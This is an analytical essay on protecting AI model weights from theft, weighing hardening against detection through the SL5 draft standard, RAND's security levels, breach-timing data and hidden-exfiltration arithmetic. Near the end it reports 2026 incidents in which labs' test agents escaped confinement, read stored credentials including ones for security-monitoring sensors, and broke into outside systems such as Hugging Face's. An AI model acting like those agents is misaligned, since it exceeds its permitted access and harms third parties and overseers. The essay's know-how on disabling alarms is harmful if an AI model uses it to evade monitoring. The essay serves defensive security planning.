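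A lab can remove causes of false alarms by hardening its network. If a server that holds the weights may run only approved software, an attempt to run anything else is rare and worth investigating. The same event means very little on an ordinary research machine, where people run new code all day. Isolation helps in a similar way, because an attempt to connect to the internet is a clear signal when it comes from a server that never needs to. Such rules would be a nuisance on the machines where researchers experiment, so a lab would gain most from them on the few systems that store or run the weights.

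The gain can be large if people have to check the alarms. Suppose the staff can investigate 100 alarms a day. With a million harmless events, there are about 1,010 alarms, and staff who choose at random will investigate on average one of the ten genuine ones. With ten thousand harmless events, they can check all 20 alarms, so hardening has made the same detector about ten times as useful. The difference is smaller if all ten malicious events belong to one theft, because a single genuine alarm may be enough to expose it. Staff who check 100 of the 1,010 alarms at random have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one genuine alarm.

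AI weakens this argument. If it sorted these alarms as accurately as Tsegai and colleagues' three-agent system did in its main test, almost half of those that reached the staff would be genuine. That would help the lab about as much as cutting harmless events a hundredfold, without new restrictions on researchers. But that system missed most of the few attack alarms that didn't come from website scanning. If it dismissed eight of a careful thief's ten alarms, the staff would see the other two among about a dozen false ones.

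Defenders can also wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of this kind, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. But the lab needs barriers to delay the intruder while defenders wait, and the longer the delay, the more carefully they can check each alarm. If the guards in the Sandia example spent an extra minute confirming each alarm, the chance of interruption would fall from 0.35 to 0.27. With the 6-minute second door, it would stay at 0.91 despite the extra minute.

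### From buildings to computers

*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, applies this kind of analysis to attacks that involve computers. Their prototype represents a site as a map of rooms and network zones, where each safeguard between two areas has a delay and a chance of detection. A simulated attacker chooses his own route and works stealthily until someone detects him, then switches to the fastest method available. The response clock starts at the first detection, and he wins if he finishes before it runs out. Running the simulation many times shows which routes attackers succeed on most often.

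One real system turned out to be much more secure than its operators had realised, because its alarms were separate from its access controls. That separation matters because an attacker may be able to hack the alarms themselves. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, added this possibility to EASI. They assume that a hacker who gets into a network can switch off every sensor and open every lock that it controls. In the method they prefer, the chance of stopping him is

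1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *C*),

where *C* is the chance that the network keeps him out, and *P* is the chance that the remaining physical protection stops him if it doesn't.

Suppose the guards in the saboteur example need only 2 minutes and so stop 91 per cent of direct break-ins. If a hacker first switches off all the sensors, *P* falls to zero, although every door is still locked. The site's protection is then only as good as *C*. If the network keeps out 75 per cent of hackers, a saboteur does better to hack it first, and a direct break-in is the better choice only if *C* exceeds 91 per cent. Gordon and Wyss conclude that a site must keep its physical and computer security in balance. *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) also used EASI and found that a cyber attack on one digital part of a model facility's protection system made the system significantly less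 effective.

An AI lab is more exposed to this problem than a nuclear site, because the sensors that watch for digital theft are largely software. If a thief can gain control of the machine that records his actions, he may be able to delete the evidence before anyone sees it. So detection needs hardening to protect the sensors, as well as to give defenders time to respond and make alarms credible.

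Digital theft differs from a break-in in other ways too, most obviously in speed. On a fast connection, a thief can copy the weights before a team that needs 4 minutes can respond, even if the alarm sounds when he starts. As in EASI, security still depends on the margin between the time the thief needs to finish and the time the lab needs to respond. An automatic cut-off can restore that margin, but each false alarm would then interrupt somebody's work, so credible alarms are even more important than they are at a fence. If people have to approve the response, the lab must delay the thief for longer, which it can do by limiting outbound data transfers.

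A thief who copies data also does not need to escape. If an intruder wants to steal property rather than sabotage it, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* allows designers to count the time he needs to get out. Bennett and Sasser do this in their second example, where a thief takes nuclear material from a storage area and must then carry it past a radiation detector, the cameras and the fence. The guards need 4 minutes to respond and have a 0.91 chance of interrupting him. If the theft were complete as soon as he left the storage area, the formula would still give 0.88, because an inner door delays him for 5 minutes after a reliable alarm.

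Without that inner door, though, the guards' chance would be 0.68 if the thief had to escape and only 0.26 if he didn't. A lab can't rely on catching a thief after the weights have left, so it needs a strong barrier behind an early alarm more than a site that guards physical objects does.

The routes into a network are also harder to list. EASI analyses one route at a time, and Bennett said its usefulness depends on whether the user can identify the important ones. Wyss, Sholander and colleagues, in *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, point out that attackers take whichever route suits them best. Their example is a 12-foot wall with a computer-controlled gate, where an intruder can get a boost over the wall from a large accomplice or have a technical one hack the gate. Engineers can find a building's doors by walking around it, but a network can have routes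 they don't know about, such as an undiscovered software flaw or a supplier's forgotten connection. MacDonald and colleagues' simulated attacker can find unexpected routes, but only among the connections the researchers mapped, and they concede that they can't map them all. A score of 0.91 on the worst known route is therefore an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower.

The numbers are less reliable too. IAEA guidance on evaluating nuclear sites recommends libraries of test data on how long barriers hold and how often sensors work. MacDonald and colleagues say such data are not widely available for computer safeguards. They illustrate their model with invented values. In these, a firewall delays a hurried attacker twice as long as a stealthy one, though one would expect the reverse. For an AI lab, the model is therefore more useful for deciding where to put alarms and barriers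 than for calculating the chance of stopping a thief.

EASI also assumes that the intruder will get through every barrier if nobody stops him, so it puts the chance of interruption at zero when there are no sensors. That assumption is reasonable for doors and fences, but some digital barriers may stop a thief altogether. A thief who steals encrypted weights and never gets the key can't use them, even if no alarm sounds.

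## The case that hardening must hold even when detection fails

Some people who work on AI security want the whole defence of the weights to work like encryption, which protects data even if nobody notices the thief. In the draft *SL5 Standard*, Thiergart and colleagues plan for the strongest class of attacker, a 1,000-person operation with up to $1 billion. Its experts are years ahead of anything public, and they can use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. The draft includes a lot of detection, but it is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if all of that detection fails.

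The case for this is that such attackers may be able to evade any monitor, and that even a single theft cannot be undone.

### Attackers who set off no alarm

Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based on detected attacks will understate the threat. The experts gave testimony rather than data, and it is better evidence that the public record is incomplete than that these attackers are undetectable, because an attack that never became public may still have been detected.

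The methods available to a state are stronger evidence. A state can use software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so no detector looks for them specifically. It can also use insiders. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, although her employers had far greater powers to vet staff than an AI lab has. RAND's experts estimated a more than 80 per cent chance that a top-priority state operation could place its own candidate inside an average technology company.

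A lab's overall detection rate can hide this weakness. Suppose criminals make 95 attempts to steal the weights and a state makes 5. If detection and response stop 95 per cent of the criminals' attempts and 10 per cent of the state's, the lab stops about 91 of the 100 but fails to stop nine in ten of the state's attempts, which it should fear most.

These figures also show why good detection may not let such a lab harden less. Suppose it wants each attempt to have at most a 5 per cent chance of success. If detection and response stop 90 per cent of the criminal attempts that get past the barriers, the barriers can let half of all criminal attempts through. If they stop only 10 per cent of the state's attempts that get past, the barriers can let through no more than 5.6 per cent. Doubling the detection rate against the state to 20 per cent would raise that limit only to 6.3 per cent, so on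 this almost flat part of the equal-protection curve a large improvement in detection replaces very little hardening.

### One success is enough

In her talk, Thiergart said that a lab whose weights are stolen no longer controls who uses the model or for what. Stopping later thefts doesn't restore that control.

If a state makes ten separate attempts and the lab has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Even if the lab has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent.

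But the same arithmetic applies to a barrier that fails one time in ten. Permanent loss is a reason to want more protection of every kind, and it favours hardening only if some barriers are more dependable than any detector. A hardware limit on outbound data may be such a barrier, because it caps the data leaving each second no matter how innocent the traffic looks or how new the thief's method is. Engineers can also measure how much data a cable carries, so the limit is an exception to Schwartau's complaint that nobody can measure a network's barriers.

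The ten attempts may not be independent either. When a lab detects an attempt, it can close the route and look for the people behind it. If a barrier stops a thief and nobody notices, he can study what went wrong and try again. So detection is useful even to a lab that doesn't trust it to stop a theft, because it limits how many attempts the barriers have to withstand.

### How the design keeps the weights in

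Thiergart and colleagues put one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other external network. It can span several sites, and traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

It contains the weight enclaves, which hold the models that the lab considers capable enough to need this protection. An enclave also contains every system that needs direct access to the weights, for example to train or run the model. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers can't write and run programs there interactively. They run most of their experiments in the outer network, where AI models can also use confined machines with few privileges to run experiments they have written.

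The hardware limit on outbound data sits at the edge of each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues call it "the hard cap" on the risk if detection fails or a thief gets around the other defences. Any data too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

The rate limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave. If it isn't, a rate high enough for normal work is also high enough for theft, and the lab needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an enclave could keep outputs small by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out. They have not yet settled on a rate, which depends on the model's size and how long the lab wants a theft to take.

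The limit also covers only one route, so it doesn't stop a thief who walks out with a drive or replaces the device that enforces it. The draft therefore calls for continuous walls around the enclaves, bans wireless devices and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. The claim that the weights stay safe without detection depends on these barriers too.

### What detection still does

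At the edge of the enclave, the lab tracks how much data leaves, looks for unusual traffic patterns and checks for steganography (data hidden inside innocent-looking files). It also monitors staff more intensively the more access they have, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest of five sensitivity levels to close monitoring of what people do on the most restricted systems at the highest. The lab can suspend someone's access if it sees warning signs. Sensors on the AI chips check for physical tampering.

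Detection matters more for material entering the lab. Training data, code and other incoming material can contain hidden attacks on the lab's models, such as examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Thiergart and colleagues consider even the best available detectors insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They therefore require all such material to stay in a physically separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing whatever the software flags. But material goes through if the software finds nothing wrong, so this barrier doesn't hold when detection fails. If a poisoned file gets through and corrupts a model, the lab has to rely on the limits inside the network to contain the damage.

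The rules for buildings explicitly let sites trade hardening for response speed. Under the 5- and 15-minute rule for guards, a site that can't get guards there in 5 minutes can lock the material away instead.

This exchange is narrow, because neither guards who arrive quickly nor a strong container removes the need for a complete enclosure, sensors on every entry point and motion detectors inside the room. The rule also fits a data centre poorly, since staff can't put a server that runs day and night into a safe when they leave. Thiergart and colleagues set no similar times for responding to a network alarm, where ten minutes could matter much more.

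### RAND's measures, level by level

RAND's 2024 recommendations show how the balance changes as the attacker gets stronger. The table lists the main measures each level adds. "Independent layers" are defences that should each remain secure even if all the others fail.

| Level | Hardening added | Detection and response added | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypted weights; access only for relevant staff; multifactor login | A log of who accessed the weights and when; basic incident response | None specified |
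| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys | Records of all sensitive interactions; responders on call at all times | None specified |
| SL3 | A few central storage locations; interfaces that make copying difficult; two people to approve sensitive code | Automatic detection of unusual activity; manual checks; honeypots; an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outbound data; chips that keep the weights protected during use | Logs that hardware protects from editing; an alert for any interaction outside known patterns | 4 |
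| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights; formal proofs that key hardware works correctly | Frequent inspections of devices for tampering | 8 |

Each security level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, so a lab can't normally skip a barrier because its monitoring is good. RAND lets detection replace hardening in one case. At SL2, a lab must control stray copies of the weights on its network, but it can either block people from making them or search for them regularly. SL3 removes this choice by requiring that employees be unable to make extra copies. The substitution is acceptable against opportunistic hackers, but not against an insider or a criminal syndicate.

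At SL5, RAND keeps all the monitoring from SL4 but adds nothing under that heading. The new device inspections come under physical security, and most of the other new measures are barriers. RAND relies mainly on isolation for the added protection against the strongest attackers.

Some of RAND's recommended measures support the view that hardening and detection depend on each other. At SL4, any change to the code that controls access to the weights should wait at least 24 hours for approval, which gives colleagues time to notice a malicious change before it takes effect. RAND also recommends devices with very few functions, partly because they produce less noise for the security team to monitor.

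The independent layers come closest to the idea that hardening must hold alone. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each layer, he gets through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. An alarm probably would not qualify as one of these layers, because it would have to protect the weights after every barrier had failed, when the thief only has to copy them.

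The calculation holds only if the layers share no weakness. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one corrupt supplier or unknown flaw defeats all of them, the chance of theft can't fall below 5 per cent however many layers the lab adds.

### The cost to research and to customers

A lab with close competitors may refuse to work this way. Brundage's warning about measures that slow research by half applies most strongly here, and Thiergart herself said that compartmentalising information to the extreme degree typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs.

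Thiergart and colleagues respond by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves. Researchers can experiment more freely in the outer network, working from an office in San Francisco instead of moving to a remote data centre. But that office must meet the same building standards, and only people with the highest of the five clearances may enter without an escort. Read literally, this rule would require a lab to give most of its researchers the highest clearance or escort them all day.

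Training across several sites would also be difficult. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly over a network, so large amounts of data have to be moved on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative and acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether such sacrifices are worthwhile. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also argued heatedly about limits on outbound data. One side considered the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while the other considered them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. In both debates, the experts disagreed about the benefits as well as the drawbacks, so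 better engineering alone won't settle either one.

The task force also answers that labs don't need to accept these restrictions yet, but should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This postpones the daily inconvenience, but not the cost of suitable buildings and chips, which a lab must plan years ahead. The lab also has to detect any spies or tampered hardware that a state has already planted before it activates SL5, because the state could otherwise bring them into the new network on the day it opens.

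Serving customers is harder still, because the isolated network has no publicly accessible parts. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all. The draft avoids much of this problem because its main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A lab could still sell access to weaker models run in ordinary data centres. But the lab decides which models need SL5 protection, and it would have a commercial reason to set the threshold high.

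RAND proposes a way to serve customers with the protected models too. Banks and other institutions already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that use the keys without releasing them. A similar device for AI would hold the weights and return answers, but its hardware would make it impossible to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. It considered SL5 as a whole unachievable at the time and expected labs to need help from the national security community.

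### Parts that do not exist yet

Even without customers, the design depends on chips that labs can't yet buy. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip to protect its memory even if an attacker controls the computer around it. They note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and that makers of commercial chips don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. Researchers have proposed a design that would check the order of operations, and labs could restrict chips to pre-approved bundles of operations. Manufacturers must build in such features before production starts, so a lab that discovers the need late can't add them.

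The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether any long-distance link can be secure against a nation-state, and how far labs can monitor employees in states such as California and Illinois, whose laws restrict monitoring. Labs there have to rely more on barriers such as the two-person rule. A lab's own security chief can certify that its buildings comply, which may provide less assurance than a government inspection.

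The document is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. Work on standards for other levels is also under way. In July, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, issued an agenda for a workshop on AI data centres. It lists a talk by Thiergart on the draft, one on a RAND standard for SL3 and one on a government framework for data-centre security.

Security staff from the leading labs have helped with the draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but stress that their contributions don't imply endorsement. The task force also advises labs directly, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a Foresight Institute profile of the task force's co-leader. Helping to write a standard doesn't commit a lab to adopting it, and the task force's stated aim is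 to give labs the option of SL5.

In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology predicts that on the current path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches Security Level 5 (SL5). In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner. Without one, a lab could have a model worth spending a billion dollars to steal before it has barriers that work without detection. It would then have to delay the model, or protect it with weaker barriers and with alarms that the most capable attackers may know how to avoid.

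## Whether an alarm comes before the weights are gone

An alarm can make up for a missing barrier only if it sounds early enough for someone to stop the theft. Whether it does depends on how long theft, detection and response take.

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, so no known case shows whether an alarm would come before the weights were gone. The nearest evidence comes from breaches at ordinary organisations and from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents that labs were testing broke into other companies' systems.

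### Breach records up to 2016

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values of the protection, detection and response times in Schwartau's rule. They searched a public database of 5,856 breaches and kept the 1,795 that involved hacking or malicious software. Only 150 of these had an exact discovery time. The victims took 198 days on average to discover the breach, with a range from 10 hours to six years.

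Exact times for the theft itself were available for just five incidents.

| Start of incident | First data left after | Victim discovered the breach after |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2 days | Days (no exact figure) |
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

In all four incidents with exact figures for the timing of both exfiltration and detection, data left before the victim noticed anything. Farhang and Grossklags consider this result very preliminary and the timing data too limited for firm conclusions.

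The database also records when the *first* data left, not when the thief finished. The difference may be small for a list of customers, but it could be large for terabytes of weights. In the July 2011 incident, a thief who needed four more days to copy a very large file would still have been copying when the victim discovered him. A lab may therefore have more time than these victims did, if something slows the copying.

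Victims discovered about 23 per cent of the breaches within 20 days, 33 per cent within 60 days and 72 per cent within 198 days. If a lab notices intruders as quickly as these victims did, and a theft of weights takes 20 days from the break-in to the last byte, the lab will notice at most 23 per cent of thieves before they finish, and it will still need time to respond. If barriers stretch the theft to 60 days, the share rises to 33 per cent. To reach 72 per cent, they must stretch it to more than six months. A lab that detects intruders this slowly can't rely on detection to make up for much weaker barriers.

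Response times are harder to find. The database has 58 usable figures for how long victims took to contain a breach. The average is 10.5 days, and about 22 per cent of these victims contained the breach within a day. These times should be counted from the break-in, but many are shorter than the discovery time for the same incident, which is impossible. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many victims reported only how long they took to recover, which would make the figures a rough measure of response time.

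Their average leaves out the extreme case of Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company. Hackers got in in 2000 and extracted its trade secrets for years. The database gives four years for discovery and ten for containment. Excluding such an outlier is reasonable, but a long, quiet theft of trade secrets is closer to what an AI lab fears than most of the other cases.

### A model that favours detection

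Farhang and Grossklags also built a model in which a longer protection time can be worth nothing. An attacker starts a new attack every *T* days, and the defender checks the system every *c* days. After a break-in, a check takes *d* days to reveal it, and the defender needs another *r* days to restore the system. If the checks are frequent enough, the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

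(*T* − *c*/2 − *d* − *r*) / *T*.

With attacks every 100 days, checks every 20 days, and 5 days each for detection and response, the defender controls the system for (100 − 10 − 5 − 5) / 100, or 80 per cent, of the time. Doubling the protection time from 5 days to 10 delays each break-in but doesn't change this share, because the attacker still keeps the system, on average, for half a checking interval plus the detection and response times. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender in this position should concentrate on detecting and responding faster.

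This advice is reasonable for a server that its owner can take back, but not for an AI lab's weights, because the thief keeps a copy after the lab regains control. Every attack in the model succeeds once the protection time has passed, and the defender can't detect an attack in progress. A lab in that position would control its servers 80 per cent of the time and still lose its weights in the first attack.

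### How long intruders stay unnoticed now

Organisations appear to discover intruders much sooner than they did in those records. In 2025 the median intruder stayed unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response company. But the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get inside companies by taking jobs there.

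Other figures are much higher. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* cites an IBM study in which organisations took 247 days on average to identify and contain a breach, six days longer than in 2025. IBM's figure includes containment, and because it is a mean, a few very long cases can raise it a great deal. If a lab's weights take half an hour to copy, both figures are still far longer than the theft.

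In 52 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion, up from 43 per cent a year earlier. Outsiders told the victim in 34 per cent of cases, and the attackers did so in 14 per cent. Organisations that found the intruder themselves did so after a median of 9 days, compared with 25 days when an outsider told them, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). Better internal monitoring probably explains part of the difference, but the intruders that victims find on their own may also be more careless.

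Data theft can be much faster than any of this. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, which covers more than 750 incidents, attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. The figure a year earlier was 285 minutes, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*, though BusinessWorld presents the 72 minutes as applying to attacks in general, not only the fastest.

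These 72 minutes and the 122 days for espionage probably describe different attackers, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, distinguishes criminals who want immediate results from spies and insiders who want to stay as long as possible. A lab has months to notice a spy but very little time to respond to a criminal. However, spies are also much better at avoiding notice, and no figure shows when during those months they take the data.

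Hardening has delays too, which detection may have to cover. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), based on a study of more than 22,000 breaches, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix critical software flaws that attackers were known to exploit, up from 32 days the year before. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start using a flaw an average of about seven days before its maker releases a fix. Until the fix is in place, a lab that relies on the flawed software has to notice the intruder or have another barrier behind that software.

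### The thefts missing from the figures

All these discovery times come from breaches that somebody discovered. If another 100 breaches went undiscovered for every 100 in Farhang and Grossklags' sample, the share that victims noticed within 20 days would be about 12 per cent instead of 23. Nobody knows how many breaches were never discovered.

Because of this gap, better detection can make the figures look worse. A company might find five intruders after 10 days each, then buy a tool that also finds one who has been there for 400 days. Its average discovery time would rise from 10 days to 75, although it now catches more intruders. A similar effect may have contributed to the recent rise in Mandiant's median, though Mandiant thinks the likely cause is the number of espionage and North Korean cases.

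Ransomware cases make the figures too optimistic for a lab, because criminals who want a ransom have to contact their victim. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, this was how the victim found out. Someone who wants to run a stolen model in secret has no reason to contact the lab.

A lab that discovers an intruder can't always tell whether he has taken anything. Mandiant describes a group of intrusions that used a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM and lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, the record of how he got in and what he did first is gone. Some intruders also delete logs. Missing logs may be one reason exact theft times are so scarce, and they leave a lab unable to judge whether its alarm came in time.

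Palo Alto Networks says that in many of its cases the victim's logs already contained the evidence during the attack, but staff had to piece it together from several unconnected systems. An AI that reads all the logs at once might have found it sooner, which is some encouragement for people who want to rely on detection. But Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and evidence is much easier to recognise once investigators know what to look for.

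### How quickly labs noticed their own agents

In 2026 some real incidents tested how quickly AI labs notice unauthorised outbound activity. The intruders were the labs' own AI agents, trying to complete tasks the labs had set them, and the incidents were not thefts of model weights. The best documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table gives the main dates, mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

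| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test take over an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff investigate but let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alarm sounds after the service breaks down; staff take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet by a new route |
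| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face and starts to contain it |

The June alarm came within about a day, which is fast for an ordinary breach. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, and OpenAI didn't take the service offline until eight days after the alarm. In July the delay was in detection. The agents had internet access for 11 days before OpenAI noticed, and it began to contain them a day later. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model hundreds of times in 11 days.

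The agents were much faster, gaining administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which summarises a talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face noticed the attack while it was under way but needed two days to end it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. By the end, the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alarm during the attack was therefore not enough to prevent all loss.

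OpenAI learned partly by luck that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Willison writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords and keys its investigators had found. OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

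OpenAI might take more or less time than this to notice a theft of weights. The agents ran in a test environment where OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and a lab may keep a closer watch on the servers that hold its weights. But the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026), and a spy would try to leave fewer traces. Axios also reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A thief with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alarms.

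Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Both have said that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test, but Anthropic may have noticed the break-ins some time before going public, so the delay doesn't show how long detection took.

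### AI speeds up break-ins more than copying

If attacks get faster, a lab needs faster detection and response just to stay as safe as before. Palo Alto Networks attributes the drop from 285 minutes to 72 to AI, which it says attackers use to explore networks, write deceptive emails and program their tools. Mandiant also found attackers using AI for similar purposes, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and it blames most successful intrusions on human mistakes and organisational failures.

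Attacks can speed up for other reasons, as one of Mandiant's figures shows. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. The median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant says this is because the two groups now work together directly instead of trading access on underground markets, and the first group often installs the second group's tools in advance.

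Verizon found that the median attacker in its data used or researched AI help for 15 techniques, but less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware it observed used techniques that were rare in existing malware. So in 2025, AI mostly helped attackers do familiar things, which existing alarms have some chance of recognising.

These figures are already old for AI. Verizon's data end in autumn 2025 and Mandiant's in December, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on newer models, including one that OpenAI had not released. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to confine them. This is one incident, and it involved many agents working at once with some safeguards off, but it is better evidence of what current models can do than an average from 2025.

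AI can speed up the work of finding flaws, taking over accounts and locating the right server, but it can't make a cable carry more data. Suppose a thief needs 10 days for that work and another 10 to copy the weights, because the lab limits outbound traffic. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the theft takes 11 days instead of 20. Without the limit, copying takes half an hour, so the whole theft takes about one day instead of 10. The lab loses nine days in both cases, but only with the limit does it still have more than a week to notice the thief. As AI gets better at breaking in, more of the time a lab has left to notice a theft comes from barriers that slow the copying.

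Defenders are using AI too, but the data do not clearly show that they have become faster overall. Organisations discovered more of their intruders themselves in 2025, but Mandiant's median discovery time and IBM's average both got longer. In Tsegai and colleagues' experiment, AI agents needed about 13 seconds to judge an alarm. That speed would have made little difference at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff had the alarm, traced it to the right test and decided to let the test run.

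Even very fast detection can be useless if the decision to respond is slow. Farhang and Grossklags give the example of an airline co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in 2014, told ground control and landed in Geneva shortly after 6 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it didn't operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

### Timing a theft on purpose

Labs could measure all of this directly by hiring a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission, to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. Mandiant already advises organisations to run realistic attacks on themselves and time how long their security teams take to detect and respond. For weights, the lab would also need to time the theft by recording when the team breaks in and reaches the file, when the first and last bytes leave, when the first alarm sounds, when someone decides to act and when the connection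 is cut. The main result would be how often the lab cuts the connection before enough of the file has left to be useful.

Such exercises would avoid the main flaw in the breach data, because the red team knows about every theft, even those the lab misses. They would also show whether detection and hardening are substitutes or complements. The lab could run the same attacks with and without an outbound limit, and with slow and fast alarms. Suppose faster alarms raise the share of thefts the lab stops from 10 per cent to 20 without the limit. If, with the limit, they raise that share from 50 per cent to 95, the two are strong complements. If they raise it only from 90 per cent to 95, the limit has made faster alarms less valuable, and the two are substitutes.

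To be 95 per cent confident that its defences let through fewer than one thief in 20, a lab would need about 59 exercises without a single failure. A lab that let through one in 20 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping 59 independent attempts in a row. Using AI agents as the attackers could make the testing faster, but dozens of attempts along the same route would reveal little about other routes.

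The red team must also be capable enough to test the lab's defenses. A few consultants working for a month can't imitate a state that spends years on an operation, but the lab can give them some of a state's advantages, such as a working staff account, a description of the monitoring system and permission to wait until the security team is busy. The staff who respond to alarms shouldn't know about the exercise, because the lab would then be measuring the response times of people who expect an alarm.

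## How much can leave unnoticed when outbound traffic is limited and checked

A slow alarm can still come early enough if the theft takes even longer. Theft of model weights can be slowed this much because the weights are very large, and because a server running a model has to send out little more than answers to users, which makes its outbound traffic predictable. A lab can cap that traffic, which is hardening, and check that the answers contain nothing else, which is detection.

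In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) name size and predictability as the defender's two advantages. The thief's main advantage is that users expect to send a model a huge number of requests every day, so a lab that sells access can't block that traffic.

### How long a hidden theft takes

Suppose a thief already controls the server and wants to send out the weights hidden in its normal traffic. Let *S* be the size of the weights after he has compressed them, *B* the amount of data the lab lets out per day, and *f* the share of that data he can use without detection. He gets *B* × *f* out each day, so the number of days he needs is

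*T* = *S* / (*B* × *f*).

An outbound limit lowers *B*, and checks on the traffic lower *f* if the lab acts on what they find. The table gives *T* for a model of 1,000 gigabytes (1 terabyte).

| Data allowed out per day | No checks (*f* = 100%) | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 100 days | 200 days |
| 500 GB | 2 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |

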